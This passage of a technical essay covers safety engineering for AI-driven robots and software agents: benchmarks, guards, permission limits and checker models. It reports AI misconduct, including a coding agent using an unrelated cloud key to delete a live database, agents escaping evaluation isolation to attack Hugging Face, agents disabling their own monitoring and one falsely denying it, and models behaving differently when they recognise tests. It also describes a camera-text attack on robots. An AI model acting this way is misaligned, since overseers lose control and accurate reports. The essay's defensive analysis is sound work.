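The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, relies more heavily on such reports. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) drew on injury records from about 100 American emergency departments and on physical limits of the kind found in industrial robot standards. One model wrote the scenarios and another criticised them. Five people then answered the same questions about each injury scenario and video, and the researchers dropped any on which the five disagreed. This makes the answer key reliable but also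 removes ambiguous cases, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to handle.

The results are from September 2025:

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the most likely injury | 319 written scenarios | 92.3% correct, averaged over GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Judge how a proposed action changes the risk | The same scenarios | 74% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury | 287 generated videos | Wrong by 0.75 seconds on average for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
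| Point only to objects the robot may handle | 164 generated images | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model |

The models did worse as the tests came closer to what a robot does. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. An error of 0.75 seconds is also large for a machine, because the warehouse robot, moving at 1.5 metres a second, covers 1.1 metres in that time, slightly more than its stopping distance.

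The models had the most trouble with the limits of the robot's own body. In one example, the prompt described the gripper as a simple clamp that could not lift anything that would twist out of it, but all three leading models pointed to an unsafe place to grip. Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on only 200 examples of listing every object in the picture, marking each as allowed or forbidden, and answering from the list. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models they compared, and its reasoning was half as long as before the training.

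Scores have risen quickly since then. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, gives these figures from Google DeepMind's charts of July 2026:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

The last row shows why launch announcements call for caution. In April, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) introduced the model of that name as Google DeepMind's safest for robotics so far. That may have been true, but by July the model scored far below two general-purpose models.

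A score of 93% is also far below what a protective function needs. The warehouse robot's scanner may miss 1 person in 36,500. The new model would miss about 1 person in 140, even if only a tenth of its errors were missed people and the rest were false alarms.

Google DeepMind released a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, alongside the new planner. This version tests models while they direct robots. According to the company's *Evals*, the planner has to refuse tasks that break operating limits, trigger a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close, keep the VLA model away from tasks it probably can't do, and ask a human about unclear instructions.

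### Recognising a hazard and avoiding it

A model that correctly identifies a hazard in a quiz may still create it when controlling a robot. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tests this in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. Its 750 tasks include ordinary chores and dangerous requests. Some requests spell out the dangerous act, some describe it only in general terms, and others are longer jobs that are safe only if the agent takes a precaution during the job. The researchers recorded how often each agent refused dangerous tasks and how often it carried them out.

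They tested nine agents, mainly with GPT-4 as the underlying model. The most cautious refused 10% of the dangerous tasks, and five refused none.

An agent that doesn't refuse may still fail to do the damage, either because it avoids the danger or because it plans badly. The researchers separate the two with a simple model:

P(completes a dangerous task it has not refused) = θ(1 − α)

Here θ is the agent's planning ability, measured on safe tasks, and α is its tendency to avoid danger. Suppose an agent completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of the dangerous ones it accepts. Then 1 − α = 0.45 / 0.60, so α is 25%. The estimate assumes that the safe and dangerous tasks are equally difficult.

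*SafeMind* (2025) also reports results on *SafeAgentBench* tasks, for an agent called LLM-Planner running on GPT-4o. The agent refused 37.0% of the dangerous tasks with detailed instructions and completed 32.3%. When the instructions were more abstract, it refused only 13.3% and completed 36.8%. It neither refused nor completed about 31% of the detailed tasks and half of the abstract ones. A better planner would probably complete more of these, so upgrading a robot's planner to make it more useful could also make it more dangerous.

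Other tests had similar results. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 had the highest success rate of the planners tested, but it completed the task unsafely in 40.99% of its runs. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, reports that some vision-language-action (VLA) models that succeeded at more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs, for example because they knocked into something on the way. In another study the survey covers, an agent discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning but ignored them in its plans. In a third, researchers stopped their tests on a real robot after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

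Refusal is also the wrong response to many hazards. The request "Put the delivery on the counter" is harmless unless the counter has a lit hob. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that guards which only block actions do badly here, because the agent should turn off the hob and then finish the job. It proposes giving the agent a store of reusable skills for dealing with such hazards.

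### Written rules

The simplest protection is to put rules in the model's prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call a set of these rules a constitution. They had a model write rules from the dangerous scenes it had helped to generate, then combined the rules into constitutions of different lengths. Before the robot acts, the model checks whether an instruction breaks a rule, gives its reason and suggests a safer alternative. If the instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the model cites the rule about fire hazards and suggests turning the stove off.

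The researchers also had models amend the rules, partly by looking for situations where a rule would give the wrong answer. This raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than using no constitution or one written by people.

People can read and edit such rules, and a warehouse operator can add its own. Long, specific constitutions also held up better than short ones when the underlying model was compromised. But answers based on the best constitution still differed from people's on about one question in six. If the same model plans the task and applies the rules, failing to recognise bleach can make it fail at both.

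### Training under a safety constraint

Rules in a prompt do little for a VLA model that has learned to move by copying demonstrations. SafeVLA, a method that Borong Zhang and colleagues at Peking University published in 2025, changes the training instead. The robot practises in simulation, earning a reward for completing the task and incurring a cost for each unsafe event, such as a collision. Training then solves

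maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ b

where E is the average over many runs and b is the permitted cost. In practice, the training program maximises reward − λ(cost − b). It raises the penalty λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Compared with the best earlier method, SafeVLA cut the total cost of safety violations by 83.58% and slightly increased task success.

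However, the limit applies only to the average. If b is 0.1 collisions per run, a policy that has ten collisions in one run out of 100 and none in the others exactly meets the limit. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this makes safety a soft goal, with nothing to enforce a boundary once the robot is working.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) describes an attempt to sharpen the boundary. A neural network learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid danger, an approximate form of reachability analysis. Training improves task performance in states that the network rates as safe, but teaches only recovery near the edge of the safe region. Across five benchmarks, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. However, the network learns from safety scores produced by a vision-language model, so training doesn't account for hazards that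 this model fails to detect.

All of these methods need the robot to make mistakes to learn, and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that unsafe exploration has very different consequences for a robot than for a chatbot. *SafeDojo* (2026) proposes letting the policy practise inside a model that predicts future video and collision risk. This avoids damaging real objects during practice, but the policy learns to avoid only the collisions that the model predicts.

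### A separate guard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduces RoboGuard, which checks the planner's plans without changing the planner. For example, if someone told the warehouse robot to wait in bay 7, which is in front of a fire door, RoboGuard would check the resulting plan.

1. The robot's map lists the places and objects around it, including the fire door.
2. A second language model receives the map and some general rules, such as "do not block emergency exits". It never receives the user's messages, so a user can't talk it out of the rules. It translates them into temporal logic for this scene: G ¬wait(bay 7), meaning "never wait in bay 7".
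3. An ordinary program checks the plan against this constraint. If the plan breaks it, the program searches for one that satisfies every constraint and departs as little as possible from the request. The robot waits in bay 6.

The researchers attacked robots controlled by language models with prompts designed to make them do harm, in simulation and on a real robot. The guard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robots carried out from 92% to less than 2.5%, without reducing performance on safe plans.

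This is a large improvement, and the third step is as reliable as a proof. But the second step depends on a language model's judgement. If the model doesn't connect bay 7 with the fire door, the program will prove that the plan obeys the wrong constraint. A guard and a planner that use similar language models may also overlook the same hazard, a problem researchers have measured in software agents.

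The planner and RoboGuard can also rely on the same camera. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes CHAI, an attack that hijacks a robot by placing deceptive text where its camera will see it. A sign reading "storage" on the fire door might corrupt the map, and RoboGuard's isolation from the user's messages would not prevent that.

### A geometric filter under the model

*VLSA* adds a lower-level filter between the VLA model and the motors, without further training of the model. A vision-language model identifies the relevant obstacle, a depth camera locates it, and the software encloses it in an ellipsoid. A control barrier function then changes each movement just enough to keep the arm outside that shape. In simulated tabletop tasks, the filter improved obstacle avoidance by 59.16% and task success by 17.25%. Task success probably rose because a robot that knocks over a bottle often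 can't finish the task.

The guarantee covers the ellipsoid, so it holds only if the vision-language model has picked the right object. It also doesn't cover hazards that depend on what the objects are, so a robot can avoid every obstacle while carrying bleach and still put it down next to bread.

### The case for understanding and the case for simplicity

The bleach example strongly supports researchers who want the model itself to provide safety. Measurements of distance and force can't distinguish a bottle of bleach from a bottle of milk, so some part of the system needs information about what bleach is. Jindal and colleagues hope that closing the gaps they found will let AI systems meet standards such as IEC 61508.

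Benchmarks of this size can't show that, however. By the zero-failure formula, a perfect score on all 319 written scenarios would show only that a model fails on fewer than about 1 in 100 similar ones. Such a score could support a claim at the weakest integrity level for a function that acts rarely, but not at a much higher level. It would also apply only to the model tested. Utomo reports that Google retired one version of its robotics planner in April 2026 and scheduled the next to shut down in August, so the model a manufacturer tested could become unavailable within months.

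Engineers on the other side say that a certified protective function must be simple enough to analyse and fast enough to predict. The large models are too slow for some uses. According to Utomo, the streaming version of ER 2 accepts at most one camera frame a second. The warehouse robot travels 1.5 metres between frames, so it could hit someone who was not in the last one.

Some developers therefore use both. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The survey *From bits to atoms* (2026) also recommends layers, from fast collision avoidance to foresight about a whole task. It treats a situation that needs a protective intervention as serious even if nobody is hurt, so testers following it would not credit the planner when the scanner prevents an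 injury.

In the warehouse, the scanner and its separate controller would still stop the robot for people. The language model would deal with hazards such as bleach and stoves, and staff would decide which jobs the robot may do. Google DeepMind's planner can also stop a robot when someone approaches, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. But Google DeepMind's safety page says the human-detection feature in an earlier version "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The new planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. That seems to include lifting boxes among people, unless other equipment makes the robot safe whatever the planner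 does.

Other equipment can prevent collisions when the language model plans badly. But the language model is the only safeguard against putting bleach on a food shelf, and nobody has shown how rarely it fails. Designers can sometimes avoid relying on it by using labels that a simple program can check. If every product has a barcode and every shelf a category, the program can keep the gripper closed when it is holding a chemical over a food shelf. This works in a warehouse, which already labels its stock, but it would not work in a home, where someone may have poured the bleach into a lemonade bottle.

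### Humanoid makers and their own risk assessments

Some manufacturers want to sell humanoids for home use next. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, note that the company 1X is already shipping its two-legged NEO to homes, and complain that manufacturers mostly publish curated demonstrations. Even basic performance figures are scarce. Utomo found 11 success rates for individual tasks on Google DeepMind's launch page for its new robotics models, and none from Figure AI or Tesla. Manufacturers also rarely publish risk assessments, and success rates are not a substitute for them.

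The most detailed public claims about a humanoid robot maker's internal safety work come from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, Figure AI's former head of product safety, filed against the company in a federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that impact tests on its Figure 02 robot produced forces twenty times the threshold of pain, which he estimated were more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, that the company gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors, and that it fired him days after his most thorough written complaints. Figure replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his allegations were falsehoods it would discredit in court. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), a December profile of Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, still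 mentioned the suit.

These are one side's claims in an employment dispute. If the force figures are right, the robot would far exceed ISO's contact limits, which are near the onset of pain, and would have to stay away from people when moving at that speed. A published test report with the robot's speed, its load and the point of contact would let outsiders check the figures without waiting for a court.

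Standards might eventually require such reports. China set out a plan for humanoid standards in August 2026, and ISO is drafting its standard for robots that balance. Eide and Holt object that the ISO robot standards, including that draft, cover forces, stops and boundaries but not judgement, such as whether a care robot can recognise that it should not hand out insulin. They work for Wybe Labs, which proposes its own certification scheme to fill this gap, so they have an interest in reporting that the gap exists.

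Eide and Holt's most useful idea is to authorise a robot for one kind of task at one site, instead of approving it in general. In their example for a hospital or care home, the robot first works under supervision for at least 400 hours, and its actions may require staff to intervene at most 0.25 times per 100 hours, or once in 400 hours. They say that these thresholds are proposals and have not been validated empirically. A 400-hour trial is also too short to show that a robot meets the limit, because even if nobody intervened, the true rate could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the limit.

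## 2023 to 2026: software agents with access to live systems

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings and vehicles. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. While working in a test copy of the software, it ran into a problem with a credential, found a key to the company's cloud account in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete a storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. Some rental firms then had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars.

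PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said he had given the agent explicit safety rules. When he asked it what had happened, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and had broken every rule. A language model can write a confession like this even if the confession is wrong about what caused the action, so logs are better evidence of the cause.

The cloud provider, Railway, described what went wrong outside the model in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The key gave access to everything in the customer's account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The same command made the backups look unavailable. Railway, which keeps separate disaster copies offsite, later recovered all the data.

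### The stock-records agent

Suppose the warehouse puts a similar agent in charge of its stock records. It logs deliveries, corrects counts and orders supplies. Its task planner is a language model. The harm it can do is mostly to data, but people can get hurt too. If it records a 20-kilogram box as weighing 2 kilograms, the warehouse robot may swing that box faster than the contact limits allow.

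The agent's main hazard is a state in which a command that would irreversibly destroy live records is about to run. As with the robot, engineers need to count how often the planner creates this state, and they need an independent protective function.

Harm is in some ways easier to limit with a software agent than with a robot. The agent can usually fail safely by leaving the records as they are, and its mistakes are easier to reverse than a physical injury because staff can restore deleted records. But human monitoring is a poor fallback, since the agent can change 40,000 records before a supervisor has read the first alert.

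### Deciding what the agent must never do

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's method of looking for unsafe commands instead of broken parts, suits software agents well. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an agent that reschedules clashing meetings and emails the people affected. In one example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and tells a colleague why. The calendar and the email program both work correctly, and the harm comes from the agent using one after the other.

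The analysts list everyone the agent affects and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one possible loss is a leak of private information. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so another is a late message. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, and turn the resulting requirements into rules that a program can check. For example, the agent must not email anyone information that should be kept private from them, and it must send each attendee one email directly after every change to a meeting.

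Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four kinds. For the stock-records agent they might look like this:

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Block | The agent may not delete a whole table of live records |
| Require | After changing a box's recorded weight, the agent must notify the robot's fleet software |
| Allow | The agent may read any stock count without asking |
| Ask a person | A supervisor must approve any write-off above £1,000 |

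In the design by Doshi and colleagues, a separate program intercepts each command and applies the rules, so the agent cannot skip them. The program needs reliable labels, such as those showing which data are private and which tools can write as well as read. If a supplier labels a deletion tool "read-only", the program will let it through. Doshi and colleagues tested the design as a mathematical model. A search of all command sequences up to a set length found leaks without the rules and none with them. They had not yet built the program for a working agent.

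The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, asks an organisation to start by listing what an agent can do, such as run code or send messages, and links each ability to risks and controls. It also covers risks from the agent's components and overall design. The framework is quicker to apply than STPA and gives a company with fifty agents a consistent way to compare them. However, an analyst who considers abilities one at a time could approve both reading the calendar and sending email without noticing that the agent could leak calendar details by email.

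In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI developers use safety engineering terms without their established meanings. A test of what a model can do, or of how well its answers match human values, is not a risk assessment, because risk also depends on the system around the model and the conditions of use. She recommends defining an operating domain first, as makers of driverless cars do.

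Developers of general-purpose models can fairly reply that they don't know where customers will use them. The warehouse operator, however, can state that its agent handles stock records for one building, and can assess the harm it could do there. Doshi and colleagues prefer agents with narrow tasks because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything.

### Tests with imitation tools

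Testers cannot safely try out a new agent on real bank accounts. In 2023, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, in which a second language model simulates the agent's tools. If the agent issues a command to delete a file, the second model generates the reply that a real computer might give. Testers can therefore try dangerous situations without building each tool. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way would also be failures in the real world.

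In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used ToolEmu to find out where agents go wrong. They collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky and made three tests from each.

| Test | What the model receives | Pass rates of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | A short summary of the situation and the action, with the question of whether it is risky | 98.5% to 99.7% |
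| Spotting | The full record of the run, with the same question | 60.4% to 88.4% |
| Acting | The run up to the point just before the risky step, which the model must continue safely | 4.9% to 25.6% |

A model may correctly answer that deleting files without checking them is dangerous, and then delete files without checking them. More capable models were slightly better at spotting risks they knew about, but the gap between spotting a risk and acting to avoid it was about as wide as in weaker models.

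Tang and colleagues kept only situations in which agents had already failed, so the last row does not show that agents act dangerously most of the time. The first two rows probably overstate how well the models recognize risk, because the right answer was always "yes, this is risky" and a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

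Tang and colleagues then tried two remedies on eight models. Written safety guidelines raised the average pass rate on the acting test from 14% to 45%. A checker, which used the same model to review each proposed action in a simplified summary, raised it to 69%. With the guidelines alone, more than half the cases still failed, which fits what happened at PocketOS.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

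An agent that passes 1,000 tests may still cause serious harm on its 100,000th request. By the zero-failure formula, the tests show only that it fails on fewer than about 3 requests in 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

A language model chooses its output partly at random, so every request has some probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, even if it doesn't happen during the test. Testers can often calculate p from the model's own output probabilities. If they can't, they repeat the request many times and count. They then give each request a score:

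ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher score means a more dangerous request. Among the highest scores, the share of requests above ψ tends to follow a simple pattern:

ln(share above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The testers fit a straight line through the ten highest scores to find a and b, then extend the line to requests rarer than any they tested. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p for the worst request by the same factor.

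Suppose testers measure how likely the stock-records agent is to delete live data. The first two rows below are measurements, and the other two are forecasts.

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ p for the worst request | Chance that it causes a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

Testers who ran each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no deletion. They would still learn from the forecast that a busy warehouse will eventually send a request with a 1 in 60 chance of causing a deletion.

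Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions meant to extract dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also gave models multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding shutdown, under many different sets of instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a model would choose such an action were off by 0.05 on average.

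A factor of ten is a wide margin for setting an integrity level, but much better than no estimate. The larger problem is that Jones and colleagues assume requests in deployment will resemble those in the test. If the warehouse starts selling online and the agent receives messages from strangers, the testers must measure again. They can also forecast only behaviour they thought to measure. And a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with real tools.

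### When an agent recognises a test

Models can recognize tests even when the requests closely resemble real ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of records from tests and from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test record as more likely to be a test in 83% of pairs containing one of each, compared with 92% for people.

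If an agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, testers can set the upper limit on its failure rate too low. Suppose the stock-records agent recognises 800 of 1,000 staged requests and always behaves well in those. If it makes no mistakes in the test, only the other 200 requests provide evidence of how it behaves at work. The upper limit on its failure rate is then 1.5%, five times the 0.3% that the testers would calculate from all 1,000. They may not know to use the higher figure, because the agent need not reveal which requests it recognised.

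Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and fully clean their exhaust only during one. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could learn to behave well only when it appears to be tested, without anyone programming it to, since training may reward good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

Testers can replay real requests and remove obvious clues that the agent is being tested, such as customers called "Test User". They can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in the first weeks of supervised work. If it attempts more forbidden commands at work than in the test, the test results understate the risk.

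### When the test itself does harm

A test can also cause the kind of harm it is supposed to predict. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

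OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, claiming that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court will have to decide whether the attack was foreseeable. A dated hazard analysis would be useful evidence for either side, because it would show what the testers had considered before they started.

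The isolation around a test is a protective function, so it needs an integrity level and tests of its own. Like the F-16 test crews, testers of a powerful software agent need a way to abort, such as a switch that cuts every connection at once and does not depend on any computer the agent can reach.

### Limits outside the model

The surest way to stop the stock-records agent from deleting the live database is to give it a credential without permission to delete databases. Like the gearing that keeps the warehouse robot at walking pace, this limit works regardless of which model the warehouse buys next.

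When the PocketOS agent caused its accident, Railway already offered keys with limited access, including a kind that covers a single project and that customers can restrict further to one environment, such as the test copy. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's setup made it easy to create a key with more access than the work required. But limited keys don't help if a key with broader access is stored in a file the agent can read. The warehouse has to find and cancel old keys, or use keys that expire within minutes.

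Designers can also make dangerous commands reversible. Railway's programming interface now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours, as its website already did, but someone still has to notice the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a table at 6 p.m. on Friday, the 48 hours run out on Sunday evening, before the office staff return. A warehouse that closes at weekends needs a longer delay or an alarm that reaches someone at home. Delays also can't undo a sent email, a completed payment or an injury from a falling box.

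Backups cover some of the remaining cases if they are independent of the live data. Suppose the agent destroys the live records once a year, and 1 in 20 attempts to restore a backup fails. The warehouse would permanently lose its records about once every 20 years. If the same credential can delete the backups too, one command may destroy both, and the loss could come in the first year. The backups should therefore be kept in a separate account, and staff should practise restoring them.

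Fixed rules on actions can block what a credential has to permit. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. For the stock-records agent, one rule might be:

- **Trigger:** the agent is about to change stock records.
- **Check:** the change affects more than 50 records.
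- **Response:** pause, and ask the shift supervisor.

A rule can also stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have the model re-examine its plan. Wang and colleagues tested the rules on household robot tasks from *SafeAgentBench*. The agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules, and none in any of the ten categories with them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds.

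However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same dangers they used to test them. The result shows that rules work well against known hazards, but they would have missed a hazard that nobody had listed. Household rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model caught only 71% of the dangerous cases. One rule did not treat heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe. Another banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water the plants. For a coding agent, some of the model's rules protected only the files named in its examples and left similar files exposed.

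Rules can also fail to block a harmful act that takes an unfamiliar form. If a rule blocks deletion, the stock-records agent can do the same damage by setting every count to zero. A limit on the number of records the agent can change covers both actions.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock exchanges had to deal with fast automatic agents long before language models. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the market access rule, which requires brokers to check orders automatically against financial limits before the orders reach an exchange. Brokers must keep these checks under their own direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading program cannot switch them off.

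On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. On that server, a setting used by the new software started an old, abandoned function, which sent orders without keeping track of those already filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market and built up unwanted positions worth over $6 billion.

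Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected these positions, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. At the average pace that morning, the system passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic limit could have acted in that time. Knight's staff had received 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, the staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too.

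The limit did not depend on understanding why the orders were wrong. The warehouse could similarly set its database to reject more than 500 changes an hour from the agent, or changes worth more than £10,000 a day. The database must enforce these limits itself, because a limit that is only written in a document gives about as little protection as Knight's did. The agent must have no access to the settings.

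### A second model as a checker

An agent's change can be small enough to stay within fixed limits and still not be the one the user wanted. Many developers ask a person to approve each action, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of these requests. The company therefore built a checker that uses another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to approve or block actions.

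Harmless actions, such as reading files, skip Anthropic's checker. For other actions, a quick first stage answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, a slower second stage reasons about the case and may allow it. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it into a bad decision. RoboGuard, the guard for robots that plan with language models, hides the user's messages instead. Anthropic's checker needs them to judge what the user authorised.

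| | False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed hazards among 52 real overreaching actions | Missed hazards among 1,000 artificial data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but more than doubles the number of missed hazards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

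Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a checker can block mostly harmless actions. If 100 of a million actions are dangerous, the checker blocks 83 of them, lets 17 through, and also blocks about 4,000 harmless ones. Anthropic makes false alarms less disruptive by letting the agent look for a safer route after a block. It stops the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the checker's errors were independent, a dangerous action would still get through within three attempts 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³).

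Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the checker with people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the checker blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests.

Adding a tired reviewer to the checker would have stopped few additional commands. The testers had blocked only six of the 116 commands the checker missed. Requiring both to approve every command would still have let 110 through, lowering the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

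These are a company's figures for its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where they could not lose their own data. People would probably take more care with their own database. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Carefully reviewing a rare, important change is a much better use of a person's time than approving a hundred actions a day.

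### Models that make the same mistakes

A checker built on a language model may fail in the same cases as the agent it checks. Knight and Leveson found such shared failures among 27 programs written by different students, and researchers have now measured them in hundreds of language models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared more errors, but accurate models from different companies also tended to make the same ones. This is a reason to doubt that more accurate models will be better at checking each other.

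Voting does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. Models also make similar errors when predicting future events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

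Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that lets engineers calculate what such a correlation costs. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the stock-records agent and its checker each wrongly accept 10% of false stock counts. If their errors are independent, both accept 1% of false counts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. If the warehouse buys its checker from another company and the correlation drops to 0.26, that share falls to 3.3%. Halving the original checker's error rate instead would help more, lowering it to 2.9%.

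The two correlations in this example are measured averages, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. Both come from a method that reads the models' internal activity. With that method, the actual rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the models, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A checker from a different company therefore provides only weak independence.

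Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Testers ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "bay 7 holds more than 40 boxes" and "bay 7 holds 40 boxes or fewer". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently accept the wrong claim. Counting the boxes in bay 7 would catch those errors too.

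A fixed limit in the database fails for different reasons than a language model does, for example because someone set it too high. It therefore adds more independence than a third or fourth model would. The model-based checker is still useful for the many small actions that no fixed rule can judge.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

An agent can also stop a checker from working by changing it. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the safety monitoring around them. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

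The same misreading of what a user has authorised accounts for most of the missed hazards that Anthropic examined. Engineers can prevent a repeat without knowing the motive, because an agent can't switch off a monitor if its credentials don't cover the monitor's settings. The market access rule requires the same separation between a trading program and the checks on it.

The false denial is a reason to keep logs that the agent can add to but not edit. The monitor should also send a regular signal to a separate system, which stops the agent if the signal ends. Railway track circuits use the same fail-safe principle. A network fault may sometimes stop the stock-records agent, but the warehouse can usually operate with records that are an hour out of date.

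### Releasing an agent in stages

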